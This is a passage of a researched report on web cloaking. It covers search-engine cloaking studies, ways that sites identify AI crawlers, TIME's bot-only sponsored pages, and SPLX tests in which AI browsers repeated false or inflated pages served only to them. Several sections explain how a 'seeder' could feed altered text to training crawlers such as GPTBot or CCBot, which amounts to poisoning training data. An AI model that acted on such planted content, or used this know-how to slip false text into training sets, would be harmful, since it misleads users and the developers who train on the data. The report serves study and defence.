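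Surprisingly, that minimum did not include home and mobile connections, even though cloakers put so much effort into their lists of addresses. The training data may partly explain this, because the counterfeit shops came from a collection of sites that tried to detect Googlebot, and a shop owner hiding only from Google has little reason to block a browser in a data centre. Cloakers who used the longer list of security companies and hosting providers might have been harder to fool. The researchers warned that anyone relying on a minimum set should retest it regularly, because cloakers would change their methods.

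### What the system found in Google's results

The researchers then ran the full system on 135,577 unlabeled addresses. Most were among the top 100 Google results for luxury brands such as Gucci and Prada. The others came from Google advertisements that promoted weight-loss products and popular apps to mobile users. The classifier flagged 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the advertisements as cloaking against Googlebot. If its false alarm rate was the same as before, false alarms would account for less than a tenth of the first figure and less than a fifth of the second.

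Like the figures from earlier studies, these don't measure how common cloaking is across the whole web, because the researchers chose subjects that attracted counterfeiters and scammers. They also assumed that Google had already removed the pages it could detect easily, which would leave mainly the more sophisticated cloakers in the sample. The sample is still good for studying how cloakers work.

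The researchers estimated which checks the cloakers relied on by retraining the classifier without the profiles that could pass a particular check, then measuring how this affected the cloaked pages it found.

| What the site checked | Cloaked search results | Cloaked advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the visitor ran scripts | 22.4% | 49.6% |
| Whether the address or user agent was Google's | 14.3% | 20.7% |
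| Whether the visitor clicked on the page | 10.6% | 18.0% |
| Whether the visitor had a referrer | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Whether the visitor used a mobile device | 4.9% | 8.5% |

In a conference talk, Invernizzi and colleagues said that IP address, user agent and referrer accounted for only about a fifth of cloaking. Dagger, which did not run scripts, would probably have missed much of the rest.

The cloakers also differed in how they delivered the scam. About 61% of the cloaked advertisements changed the page's content without changing its address, so a detector that only looked for redirects would have missed them. About one in seven of the cloaked search results sent crawlers such as Googlebot an error message instead of a decoy page.

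### Asking users' browsers to compare

Invernizzi and colleagues thought their system was good enough for the cloaking of its time but did not expect this to last. Crawlers would need a new disguise for each new check that cloakers added. For example, if a site showed its scam only to customers of one mobile network, a crawler operator would need a connection to that network. Cloakers would also lose some real customers with each check they added.

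The researchers proposed ending this competition by using real users' browsers, as Najork had suggested. Google could attach a short summary of the crawler's copy to each search link, and the browser could warn the user if the loaded page was very different. Alternatively, browsers could send Google summaries of the pages they loaded, and Google would fetch a page again before acting on a mismatch.

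Neither plan is simple. On a news site, the crawler's summary would soon be out of date. A summary of a page that requires a login might reveal private information. Attackers could send false reports to get a competitor removed. Honest users would normally outvote them, but an obscure page might have too few honest visitors to do so.

Duan and colleagues built the browser comparison as a Chrome extension called Cloaker Catcher. When a user clicks on a Google result or advertisement, the extension checks whether the site is on a list of known good or bad sites, or whether the user has visited it before. If not, the extension sends the address to a server, which returns a model of the crawler's copies. The extension then compares the user's page with this model on the user's own computer. If the server has no model, it starts building one by crawling the page five times, an hour apart, so the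 first visitors to a new page get no protection.

The model consists of simhash fingerprints of the page's text and HTML tags. The text looks suspicious if

d > R + μ + Tσ

where d is the distance between the user's fingerprint and the average of the crawler's. Roughly speaking, μ is the usual distance among the crawler's own copies and σ is how much that distance varies. R allows for lasting but harmless differences, such as advertisements that only people see, and T controls how much extra variation the system tolerates. For text, Duan and colleagues set R to 15 and T to 2.1. On a page that never changes, μ and σ are both 0, so the system tolerates 15 differing bits out of 64. On a page where μ is 4 and σ is 2, it tolerates 23.

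In a test on 6,503 labelled pages, Cloaker Catcher caught 97.1% of the cloaked ones and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the others. The comparison typically took about a tenth of a second. Advertisers pay for each click, so a crawler that clicks on advertisements costs them money and amounts to click fraud. Cloaker Catcher avoids this by checking only clicks that people were going to make anyway.

Cloaker Catcher reduces users' privacy because its server receives the address of every unfamiliar page that they open from a search. The page's content never leaves the user's computer, not even as a fingerprint, which is an improvement on Najork's toolbar. Duan and colleagues pointed to a way of hiding the address by requesting models in batches, but did not implement it.

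They also surveyed Google's results, using crawlers that imitated both users and Googlebot. About 2% of the results were cloaked for search terms that attract abuse, such as gambling and medicines, and 0.36% for generally popular searches. For advertisements, the figures were 0.32% and 0.07%. These rates are far lower than those Invernizzi and colleagues found, partly because the search terms differed. Another part of the reason is that the imitation Googlebot did not use Google's IP addresses, so the survey could have missed sites that checked them. Cloaker Catcher was designed mainly to catch those sites, but the survey did not test whether it could.

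Duan and colleagues state that Cloaker Catcher assumes the version of a page served to the crawler is trustworthy and the version served to users is not. This makes sense for scams, where people get the harmful version, but not for pages that a seeder serves only to AI training crawlers.

### Rules and penalties

Detection deters cloaking only if the sites that are caught face a penalty. Under Google's current spam policy, they may rank lower or not appear in its search results at all. Google finds some violations with automated systems, and its staff can also review and penalise sites manually. The policy's examples of cloaking include adding keywords to a page only when a search engine requests it.

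The written rules used to be stricter. Google (2008) told site owners that they were in a "high-risk category" if the file Googlebot received was not identical to the one a typical user received, and suggested programs that could check this. The definition quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Changing A Bit Of Content Based On IP Address* (2021) still did not mention intent, although the article said Google was unlikely to penalise harmless changes. The current test of intent makes more sense, since comparison crawls find many differences that deceive nobody.

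Besides the exceptions for paywalls and script-free copies, Google lets sites vary their pages by location. A site that blocks visitors from the United States but admits those from Australia should apply the same rule to Googlebot, based on where the crawler appears to be. It must not create a separate rule for Googlebot. Google also accepts redirects for ordinary purposes, such as moving a site to a new address or taking people to an internal page after they log in.

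The best-known penalty came in February 2006, when Google removed the carmaker BMW's German site, bmw.de, from its index. Cutts announced the removal in *Ramping up on international webspam*. A crawler that requested the site's page about new cars received text written for search engines, while a script in the page immediately sent people's browsers to a completely different page. The hidden pages repeated popular search terms such as "new cars" and "used cars", according to DW's *Google Removes BMW's German Web Site From Search Index* (2006).

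BMW denied doing anything wrong. According to The Irish Times' *Google removes BMW from results*, the company argued that people who searched for a used car reached a page about used BMWs, which was what they wanted. That is a reasonable defence against a charge of misleading customers, but it does not answer the complaint about rankings, because the pages competed for a place in the results with text that no visitor would read.

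Cutts wrote that before the site could return, Google would probably want to know who had created the pages and be assured that they would not reappear. BMW took them down, and Google restored the site within a week, as Cutts confirmed in *Recent reinclusions*. Many website owners who commented on the post were angry. Some said that their own sites had been missing from Google for months without explanation and suspected that a large company had received special treatment.

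Cutts replied that Google had to balance removing spam against helping people find a particular site. Someone who searches for BMW expects to find BMW, so a long ban would also have made Google's results worse. The threat of removal is probably weakest against spammers who can move to a new address. Removal can also punish the wrong people, since hackers often add cloaked pages to other people's sites, and the owners may not know.

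## How a website can recognise an AI training crawler

A website can get most AI training crawlers' addresses for free, because the organisations that run the crawlers publish them. Search cloakers paid $350 a year for a list of crawler addresses.

AI companies publicly identify their crawlers to help honest site owners. Many publishers want to keep their pages out of AI training, and they usually say so in robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may fetch which parts of a site. In December 2025, 75% of 100 leading British and American news sites blocked CCBot and 62% blocked GPTBot, according to a survey cited in *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026). Site owners have to list crawlers by name in robots.txt, so AI companies have to name their bots and explain what each one does. Because anyone can copy a name, the companies also publish the network addresses their bots use.

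### Names, purposes and addresses

OpenAI has separate bots for separate jobs. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training data, OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search results, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when it is needed to answer a user's question. Anthropic also has a separate bot for each of these three jobs. The table shows the main bots in late 2026.

| Name | Operator | Purpose | What a site can check |
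|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Training | Address list |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI | Search index | Address list |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Users' requests | Address list |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Training | Address list |
| Claude-SearchBot | Anthropic | Search index | Address list |
| Claude-User | Anthropic | Users' requests | Address list |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Public archive, used for training | Address list, reverse DNS |
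| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | Training | Address list |
| Meta-WebIndexer | Meta | Search index | Address list, some signatures |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Amazon's products, including AI | Address list |
| Googlebot | Google | Search index and training | Address list, reverse DNS |
| Google-Agent | Google | Users' requests | Address list, reverse DNS, some signatures |

To recognise GPTBot, a server looks for "GPTBot" in the user-agent string and then checks whether the request came from an address on OpenAI's list. According to PPC Land, that list had 21 blocks of addresses in August 2026, most of them in Microsoft's cloud. The list's creation date was 30 October 2025, so it had apparently not changed for about ten months.

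Other lists change with little warning. PPC Land reported that in August 2026 Apple added 4,656 addresses to the list for its crawler, Applebot, in a single update. A site still using a saved copy of the old list would have lacked two thirds of the addresses.

OpenAI has a separate address list for each bot, so the address alone shows which bot is visiting. Anthropic's bots appear to share one list, so an address on it shows only that the visitor belongs to Anthropic. The site then has to rely on the bot's name to tell a training visit from a search visit. This is fairly safe, since an impostor can't send requests from Anthropic's addresses and Anthropic has little reason to mislabel its own bots.

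If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI says it may crawl a page once and use the copy for both training and search. If a seeder shows altered text only to GPTBot, OpenAI might therefore train on the unaltered copy that OAI-SearchBot collected, or use the altered copy in ChatGPT's search results, where people could notice it. The seeder could avoid both problems by blocking OAI-SearchBot in robots.txt, but the site would then disappear from ChatGPT's search answers.

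### CCBot, one visit for many developers

Anyone can download Common Crawl's archive for free, and many developers build training sets from it. A page that CCBot visits once can therefore reach companies and universities that never send their own crawlers.

CCBot is also one of the easiest crawlers to recognise. It identifies itself as CCBot/2.0 and now runs on IP addresses reserved for it. As of 29 November 2024, Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed three small blocks and a single address, 21 addresses in all, plus a block in the newer IPv6 format.

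A site can also verify CCBot by reverse DNS, since its host names end in crawl.commoncrawl.org, as the example on Common Crawl's *CCBot* page shows. The IPv6 block has no reverse DNS, so a site has to check those visits against the list. Common Crawl recommends verification because it knows of other crawlers that pretend to be CCBot.

A seeder who can recognise CCBot still can't make it visit a particular page. Common Crawl usually archives a random selection of a site's pages. The seeder can help CCBot find the right pages with a sitemap, a file that lists a site's addresses, because CCBot reads any sitemap that robots.txt mentions. The seeder also can't choose who uses the archived copy. Altered text meant for one company's model would be available to any researcher and to every developer who downloads that part of the archive.

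### Google-Extended, a setting without a crawler

Google lets sites refuse AI training through a robots.txt entry called Google-Extended. No Google crawler uses that name. Googlebot or another existing Google crawler fetches the page as usual, and Google then checks the entry to decide what it may do with the copy.

The Google-Extended setting covers both the training of future Gemini models and grounding, which means giving Gemini material from Google's search index while it answers a question. Rijo explains that blocking Google-Extended does not affect a site's place in Google Search or keep the site's text out of the AI-generated answers that appear there.

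A site can apply the setting to some pages and not others, so a seeder could allow Gemini to train on one page and withhold the rest of the site. This gives the seeder some control over which pages Google uses for training, but the seeder can't make the training copy of a page differ from the search copy, because both come from the same crawl. Any text altered for Gemini would also go into Google's search index. It could then appear in search snippets, where a system like Dagger could compare it with the page users see, and the site would risk a penalty for cloaking.

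Other companies besides Google combine these uses. In *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, Fox (2026) warns that when customers of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, choose to block AI training, they also block Googlebot, Microsoft's Bingbot and Applebot, presumably because the operators can use a single crawl for both search and AI. Combining crawls makes these companies harder targets for a seeder than OpenAI or Anthropic, although they did not do it for that reason.

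In October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared robots.txt entry for refusing AI training. Like Google-Extended, it lets a site refuse training but not supply a separate page for training. Anthropic began to recognise the entry on 30 October, and Fox expects the standard to arrive in early 2027. At Google it will cover grounding as well as training, according to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026).

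### How often impostors use these names

HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) measures how often other software pretends to be an AI crawler. The company took two weeks of requests to its customers' sites in July 2025 that used the names of 16 known AI bots, and checked where they came from. It classed 5.7% of them as forged, which came to more than 2 million requests a day.

Most of these requests used the name ChatGPT-User. About one in six requests under that name was forged, roughly 2 million a day against 10.1 million genuine ones. For GPTBot, the forged share seems to have been about 1.5%. (HUMAN Security labels this figure as a share of all forged traffic, but the other percentages in its chart match the share of each bot's own requests that were forged.) The company suggests that impostors prefer to imitate bots that fetch pages for users because site owners often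 let those bots in, hoping to attract readers.

Many impostors copied more than the name. Most of the forged ChatGPT-User requests came from the same part of Microsoft's cloud as the real ones, and some came from addresses very close to those on OpenAI's list. One such address, 40.84.221.0, sent over 14,000 requests, and the nearest listed blocks begin at 40.84.221.208.

Some of these could have been genuine visits from addresses that OpenAI had not yet listed. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, treats them as deliberate deception. The traffic pattern supports its view, because the suspected forged traffic stayed at about the same level every day, while the genuine traffic rose and fell with people's use of ChatGPT.

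GreyNoise (2026) studied a different kind of impostor, software that used the names of AI crawlers while searching for passwords and access keys that careless site owners had left exposed. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, GreyNoise saw requests under six AI crawler names from the same 824 addresses, with almost equal numbers for each name. These addresses belonged to a larger group that imitated 13 crawlers from eight companies. GreyNoise found none of the 824 addresses on the lists published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Amazon.

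The fake ClaudeBot used the same user-agent string as the real one, but none of the requests under the six names was for robots.txt, the file that the real ClaudeBot requested most. GreyNoise also recorded 263,849 visits from "Google-Extended", all of which must have been forged because no such crawler exists.

GreyNoise recorded these visits on its own network of sensors, so its counts do not measure how common impostors are on ordinary websites. HUMAN Security's percentages are more useful for that, but they come from one company's customers and are more than a year old.

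Many sites seem not to check addresses. PPC Land reported that the security company DataDome visited 698,214 websites under the name of an AI assistant, and 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged the fake visitor. Some of those sites probably admit all visitors.

### Verification also helps cloakers

HUMAN Security and GreyNoise both advise site owners to check the IP address of any visitor that claims to be an AI crawler. A seeder can use the same check to decide which visitors get the altered text, as cloakers do in search. But the check itself is not a sign of cloaking, because so many visitors impersonate AI crawlers that verifying them is ordinary security advice.

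A site that runs this check can also detect a researcher who only copies GPTBot's name. Wang and colleagues got around the same problem in search by using Google Translate. Asking ChatGPT to open the page would not work in the same way, because the request would arrive under the name ChatGPT-User, from an address on the ChatGPT-User list, and the seeder could easily tell it from GPTBot. Asking Claude would also fail, because the request would carry the name Claude-User.

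Operators could make their crawlers harder to single out by not publishing their addresses, but honest site owners would then have no good way to detect impostors. In February 2026, PPC Land reported that site owners had no reliable way to confirm that a visitor calling itself ClaudeBot was genuine. Anthropic has since published its address list. GreyNoise has also described the technical fingerprint that the real ClaudeBot's software leaves in its requests, and advises sites to admit a visitor only if both the fingerprint and the address match. A seeder who used both checks would rarely show the altered page to the wrong visitor.

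### Signed requests

Address lists go out of date, and cloud companies reassign addresses from one customer to another. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, lets a bot prove its identity with a cryptographic signature instead. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes how it works:

1. The operator creates two linked keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed place on its own website.
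2. For each request, the bot uses the private key to calculate a signature. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting and the time at which the signature expires. The bot attaches the signature to the request, along with directions to the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Only someone with the private key could have produced a signature that passes.

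A copied signature is of little use. Each signature covers the name of the site the bot is contacting, so that site can't reuse it to pose as the bot elsewhere. Signatures also expire quickly. The draft standard recommends a limit of 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the proposal as a working draft on 1 September 2026. Its use is still patchy. Google signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent, which browses the web on users' behalf. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep using addresses, reverse DNS and names alongside it. OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, which also works for individual users.

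Meta seems to have started signing some requests around 12 October 2026, without announcing it. Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that a researcher at DataDome had noticed signatures on a small number of requests from Meta-WebIndexer and from Muse, Meta's personal assistant. The researcher did not mention Meta-ExternalAgent, the bot that collects pages for training.

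The bots known to sign their requests mostly fetch pages for users or for search, and sites still recognise the main training crawlers by IP address. If those crawlers start signing their requests, impersonating them will become practically impossible without stealing a key. That would help honest sites, but it would also let a seeder confirm that a visitor is a real crawler without maintaining a list of addresses.

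### Which crawlers run JavaScript

A seeder may not need to recognise a crawler that does not run JavaScript, because JavaScript cloaking uses the same file for every visitor. The file would contain the altered text, and a script would hide that text from people.

In December 2024 the hosting company Vercel and the search consultancy MERJ reported that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, ByteDance and Perplexity did not run scripts, although some downloaded script files. Google's and Apple's crawlers did. Those findings may no longer hold, because an operator can add this ability at any time without telling anyone, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions it in its public description of its crawlers. CCBot is based on Nutch, an open-source crawler that by default saves the file a server sends without running its scripts.

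A seeder can test whether a crawler currently runs scripts by including a script that sends a short message back to the server. If GPTBot fetches the page several times and the message never arrives, GPTBot probably isn't running scripts.

A serious weakness of this method for the seeder is that everyone receives the altered text, so anyone can find it by viewing the page's source code or fetching the page with a program that ignores scripts. Recognising crawlers by address takes more work but leaves nothing suspicious in the public copy.

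### Visitors a site cannot recognise

All these methods depend on the operator openly identifying its crawler. A crawler that uses an ordinary browser's name and an unlisted address looks much like a person, so a seeder's site would send it the page it shows people. In 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers that disguised themselves this way.

The same happens when an AI developer buys or licenses text that another company collected. HUMAN Security found impostors copying news, education and property sites in bulk, and the sites' owners could not know where the copies would end up. A seeder's site would treat these scrapers as members of the public or as impostors, and in either case could send them the version that people see. A model later trained on such a copy would learn from that version.

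AI agents that use web browsers are also hard to recognise. Some identify themselves, and Anthropic has a separate name, Claude-Agent, for the browsers it hosts. But Muse browsed and shopped for people from cloud servers without identifying itself until Meta began its test of signatures. An agent that runs inside a person's own browser can be even harder to recognise, because its requests come from that person's address. These agents fetch pages to carry out tasks, not to build training sets, so a seeder loses little by showing them the user view.

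A site that serves an altered page to CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, can also reach developers whose own crawlers it would never have recognised. A developer who trains on Common Crawl's data downloads it from Amazon's storage service and sends no request to the original site. Every later user of that archive therefore gets the altered version. The site can't tell who is using the copy or when, and it can't take the copy back by changing the page.

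## Pages that are already served only to AI bots

Some site owners feed decoy text to training crawlers they want to keep away. The best-documented AI-only pages belong to the American magazine TIME. On 28 July 2026, TIME began placing advertisements in a version of its website that only AI bots receive, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026).

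On most days TIME gets more visits from bots than from people, its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said in Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*. TIME had recently begun to block AI bots by default and admit only those on an approved list, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. The list has about 70 bots. In June TIME also started converting its pages to markdown, a text format that marks headings and links with simple symbols and leaves out the design and images. Mobian, a New York advertising company, converts the pages and produces the advertisements served to AI agents. The first advertisers were Ally Bank, an online bank, and the Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional association.

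Mobian turns an advertiser's brief into a list of questions and answers about the brand. Once the advertiser approves the list, TIME adds it to selected markdown pages, with at most one advertisement per page. Mobian then asks AI search engines the same questions and scores how often they mention the brand and how favourably and accurately they describe it.

The advertisers are paying to try to change what AI systems say about them. "When you influence ChatGPT, you're influencing potentially all of ChatGPT," Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, told Digiday. In Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents*, Howard described the aim as getting brand facts into the "knowledge layer of the AI". This makes the advertisers close to seeders. But Mobian tests AI search engines, which can look up pages while answering, so a good score would not show that a model had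 learned anything in training.

Howard believes that AI companies keep what their bots collect. As evidence, Howard told The Media Copilot that AI systems send some TIME articles more visitors than TIME can find citations for. This is weak evidence that the companies train on those articles, because a search index also stores pages and TIME may be missing some of the citations.

### What two testers received

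In *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, software developer Vincent Schmalbach (2026) describes fetching one TIME health article repeatedly from the same computer, changing only the user-agent string. When he identified as Chrome or Googlebot, the site returned the ordinary web page, 303,235 bytes of HTML. When he identified as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, it returned 13,409 bytes of markdown, less than a twentieth of the size.

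That article had no advertisement, but some of TIME's list and section pages did. When Schmalbach made a request as ClaudeBot for TIME's list of the best inventions of 2025, the markdown included a long set of questions and answers about Ally Bank. The business section had a similar block about PMI, including a claim that certified project managers earn 16% more. Neither advertiser's text appeared in the pages people get.

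*How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents* (Lane, 2026) reports a similar test from a few days earlier. Kin Lane, who writes about APIs, found ads on about a quarter of the markdown pages, including news articles. The results of the two tests matched for most of the bots but differed for GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler.

| Name the tester used | Schmalbach's result | Lane's final result |
|---|---|---|
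| Chrome, Googlebot | Ordinary page | Ordinary page |
| ClaudeBot, OAI-SearchBot, PerplexityBot | Markdown | Markdown |
| GPTBot, ChatGPT-User | Refused | Markdown |
| Claude-User | Not reported | Markdown |
| Common Crawl's and Meta's crawlers | Not reported | Refused |

Schmalbach concluded that TIME was deciding for each bot whether to serve it the markdown. Lane had at first concluded much the same, because the site refused GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User. TIME seemed to be turning away bots that collect training data or fetch pages for individual users, while selling advertisements shown to those that feed AI search.

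Lane had made those requests with curl, a command-line program for fetching web pages. When Lane sent the same user-agent strings from a Python program, the site returned the markdown, with advertisements, for all three. Lane concluded that the earlier results reflected the use of curl, not Time's policy.

Lane's explanation is that the site's defences recognised curl by the way it opens an encrypted connection. A program starts such a connection by telling the server which encryption methods it supports. The details vary from program to program, so they work as a fingerprint, called a TLS fingerprint after the encryption standard. A visitor that identifies itself as GPTBot but connects like curl is therefore suspect. Fastly, which delivers TIME's pages, sells a service that checks for this.

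Lane reached this explanation by elimination, after changing the other details of the request had no effect. It is plausible but incomplete, because Python is also a scripting tool and its requests were not blocked. Curl could also fetch pages when it identified itself as Chrome, and apparently when it identified itself as ClaudeBot. The defences must have been stricter about some names than others, perhaps because they had fingerprints for only some of the real bots. A change of policy between Lane's two tests would also explain the results, but Schmalbach published the same refusals two days after Lane's article, which makes that less likely.

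Repeating every test with a second, unrelated program is a useful check for anyone auditing a site with a copied crawler name. If the results differ, at least one of them was affected by the program used. Lane also recommends requesting a page several times under the same name to see what changes by itself. On TIME's pages, a code identifying the individual request always changed. Schmalbach took this to mean that the system logs a separate ad impression, or one showing of an advertisement, each time a bot reads the page. If so, and if Mobian doesn't filter them out later, the many impostors that use AI crawlers' names are inflating the figures that advertisers see.

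Even with a second program, Lane and Schmalbach were not connecting from OpenAI's or Anthropic's addresses, so they could only find out what TIME sends to visitors using an AI bot's name. The real GPTBot probably gets the same page, given what TIME is selling, but neither test could confirm it. The tests worked only because TIME, unlike a site that checks addresses, gave its AI-only pages to visitors based on the name they used.

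If TIME refuses the real CCBot too, the sponsored pages never enter the archive that Common Crawl builds with that crawler, where anyone could look them up. Google's training data should not contain them either, because Google has no separate training crawler and Googlebot seems to get the ordinary page.

TIME's robots.txt did not mention AI agents. Its llms.txt, a file in which some sites give instructions to AI systems, allowed OpenAI, Perplexity and two other companies and disallowed everyone else. Yet the site served markdown to every Anthropic bot name that Lane tried. The llms.txt file may be out of date, since TIME says it admits about 70 bots.

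### How much of the page is advertising

Lane found that the advertiser's material made up between 41% and 70% of the bytes on the pages with advertisements. This material came directly after the headline, before the journalism. The PMI block took up about 20 kilobytes on pages of about 30 kilobytes.

These percentages somewhat overstate the amount of distinct advertising text. The Ally block gives its questions and answers in ordinary text, then adds machine-readable structured data that normally repeats them. It also contains long tracking links and legal disclaimers. Discarding the structured data and the links would reduce the share of advertising, though it would still be high for a magazine page.

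The questions are ones people might ask a chatbot, such as which online banks charge no cash machine fees. Each answer names Ally first and is vague about its competitors. There are also tables of facts about the bank with a column for sources, which Lane thinks are meant to make an advertiser's claims look like cited facts to a retrieval system.

### Whether the practice has changed

The technology news site The Register repeated the experiment in early August. It used tools that simulate crawlers and got the same results as Schmalbach, according to MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier*. Linux Magazine's *Ready for the Slopfest?* adds that The Register also checked several other TIME pages. The results are therefore unlikely to come from one tester's mistake. But simulated crawlers are not the AI companies' real crawlers, so the replication has the same limitation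 as the original tests.

In September Howard told The Media Copilot that TIME's position was unchanged. By late October TIME had held more than 30 meetings with interested brands, and several new advertisers were starting campaigns, according to Le Fil IA's *Pourquoi les éditeurs ajoutent des publicités invisibles destinées aux agents IA* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a report by The Information. The business seems to be growing. The August tests can't show whether TIME still identifies bots the same way or still serves GPTBot the advertisements.

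A rival company, Oasy, adds a sponsored passage to a publisher's ordinary HTML when an AI crawler fetches the page. This would be harder to notice than TIME's markdown because an auditor would have to compare the text, not just check the format. Oasy's co-founder Choy Travers told Digiday that these advertisements were already running but would not say where.

### The argument about the label

TIME's main defence is that it hides nothing from the AI companies. Each advertisement opens with a line that labels it as sponsored content and names the advertiser, though no rule requires this. Marketing Brew reports that each one also ends with a note on its sources and a notice that the advertisement is over. Howard calls this "the most transparent and cleanest way" to present the information to a crawler. Goodhart argues that AI systems often give people worse answers because they get facts about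 brands wrong, and that a model can weigh the advertiser's information and ignore it.

Lane accepts that the label is more disclosure than the advertising industry usually offers, but objects that it gets separated from the claims it covers. Many retrieval systems split a page into pieces, index the pieces separately and give the model only those that best match a question. A system that uses pieces of 2,000 characters would split the PMI advertisement into about ten. The label would be in the first and the closing notice in the last, while the eight in between would contain only PMI's claims, which would appear to be published by TIME. If someone asks whether certification raises a project manager's pay, the best match could easily be one of those eight.

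Mobian marks the beginning and end of each advertisement with hidden comments that software can read, so an AI company could find the whole block before splitting the page. Lane noted in August that no AI company had said it did this. Mobian could also fix the problem itself by labelling every answer. That would be good for users, but it might be bad for business, because the more reliably the label survives, the easier the advertisement is to discard. The host of The Media Copilot's podcast asked Howard why a model that can cleanly separate the advertisement from the article wouldn't throw the advertisement away.

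Perplexity, an AI search company that licenses TIME's journalism, said within two weeks of the first reports that it had blocked TIME's advertisements from influencing its search index, according to Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time's ads served to AI agents, calling them 'deceptive'*. It also warned that publishers who use such advertising could get a lower trust score in the index. Perplexity did not explain why it considered the ads "deceptive" or how the block worked. TIME later met with Perplexity and went through the markdown and HTML versions side by side, but neither company changed its mind. Howard says Perplexity's crawlers visit as often as before.

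TIME has the stronger argument about what it tells AI companies, because a crawler operator that reads the whole page can see who paid for what. The person who reads the AI's answer is worse off, because the label may be gone and TIME's public page, where they would check the claim, doesn't contain it.

### When a version for machines counts as cloaking

Many sites now offer markdown without advertisements to AI bots. Mobian estimates that about 15% of brands have markdown versions of their pages. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of the web, can produce them automatically. Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare's Markdown for Agents AI feature has SEOs on alert* explains that when a visiting program asks for markdown in its request, Cloudflare fetches the site's ordinary HTML, converts it and returns the result. This can cut the text a model has to process by up to 80%.

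Cloudflare's feature serves the text of the public page as markdown to any visitor who asks for that format, whether a person or a bot. Lane checked whether TIME's site worked this way and found that it instead chose the version by identifying the visitor.

Even Cloudflare's system can be abused. The search consultant David McSweeney showed that it passes the request for markdown on to the original site, which suggests that the visitor is an AI agent. The site can then send Cloudflare a different HTML page, which Cloudflare will convert to markdown. Cloudflare could prevent this by removing the request for markdown before it reaches the site.

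Staff at the large search companies dislike the idea of separate pages for bots. Google's John Mueller called converting pages to markdown for bots "a stupid idea", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Mueller Calls Markdown-For-Bots Idea 'A Stupid Idea'*. Mueller argued that AI models have learned from ordinary web pages from the start, and asked, "Why would they want to see a page that no user sees?" He and a Google colleague, Martin Splitt, also objected that when a bot-only version breaks, no reader is there to complain, Search Engine Journal reported.

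Fabrice Canel of Microsoft's Bing said that his company would crawl the ordinary page anyway to check that the two versions were similar. This comparison crawl makes separate versions tolerable for a search engine, but it also removes much of their benefit because the crawler has to fetch everything twice. The consultant Jono Alderson said that once a site publishes a second version for machines, every AI company has to decide whether to trust, check or ignore it.

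Mueller mostly said that the pages were pointless. PPC Land went further than he did by reading his remarks as an appeal to Google's ban on cloaking. Practical Ecommerce's *AI Bots Don't Need Markdown Pages* also doubts the pages' value, since the tests its author had seen brought more visits from bots but no better visibility in AI answers. But it distinguishes them from traditional cloaking, because they aim to make a page easier for a bot to fetch.

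A faithful conversion should not count as cloaking, because its content is materially the same as the original's. TIME's sponsored pages are different, since half or more of their text may be absent from the public version. Lane calls them textbook cloaking. They probably don't break Google's policy, which concerns attempts to manipulate search rankings, because Googlebot appears to get the page that people see. Wu and Davison's definition of semantic cloaking also requires deception, and whether TIME's pages are deceptive depends largely on whether the label reaches anyone.

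The distinction may soon become unclear. In February 2026, five months before TIME's advertisements appeared, the search consultant Lily Ray asked what would happen when markdown files stopped matching what users see and AI companies found spam in them (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable).

### Experiments with deliberately false pages

Two security companies have tested what happens when the AI-only version of a page is false or malicious. In both tests, an AI system retrieved the page while working on a request, and the page affected what the system did next. Neither company trained a model on the page, so the tests don't show whether such text would pass through a curation pipeline or change what a model has learned.

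SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a website for an invented designer. Human visitors saw an ordinary portfolio, but the server sent a damaging false account of the designer's career to visitors it recognised as AI tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and OpenAI's Atlas browser. Atlas and other tools repeated this account, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity warned that anything was wrong.

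This test was easy for an attacker to pass because the designer was invented. Nobody else had written about the person, so the tools had nothing to contradict the page. A false claim about a well-known company would have to compete with many other sources.

SPLX's second experiment is more informative because it includes a comparison. The company wrote a job advertisement and put five invented candidates' résumés online. Four were the same for everyone, but the server gave AI tools an exaggerated version of the fifth. Atlas scored the fifth candidate 88 out of 100 and ranked that résumé first. When SPLX gave the same model the versions that people see, as downloaded files, the fifth candidate scored 26 and came last. The other four candidates' scores didn't change, so the switch from web pages to files probably didn't cause the drop.

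The experiment showed that Atlas did not check whether the page it received was the public one. The higher score is unsurprising in itself, because the résumé was better, but an employer who opened the same link would have seen a weak candidate and no explanation for the score of 88. SPLX sells security products for AI systems and reports only one set of scores for each condition, so the result is best taken as a demonstration that this can happen.

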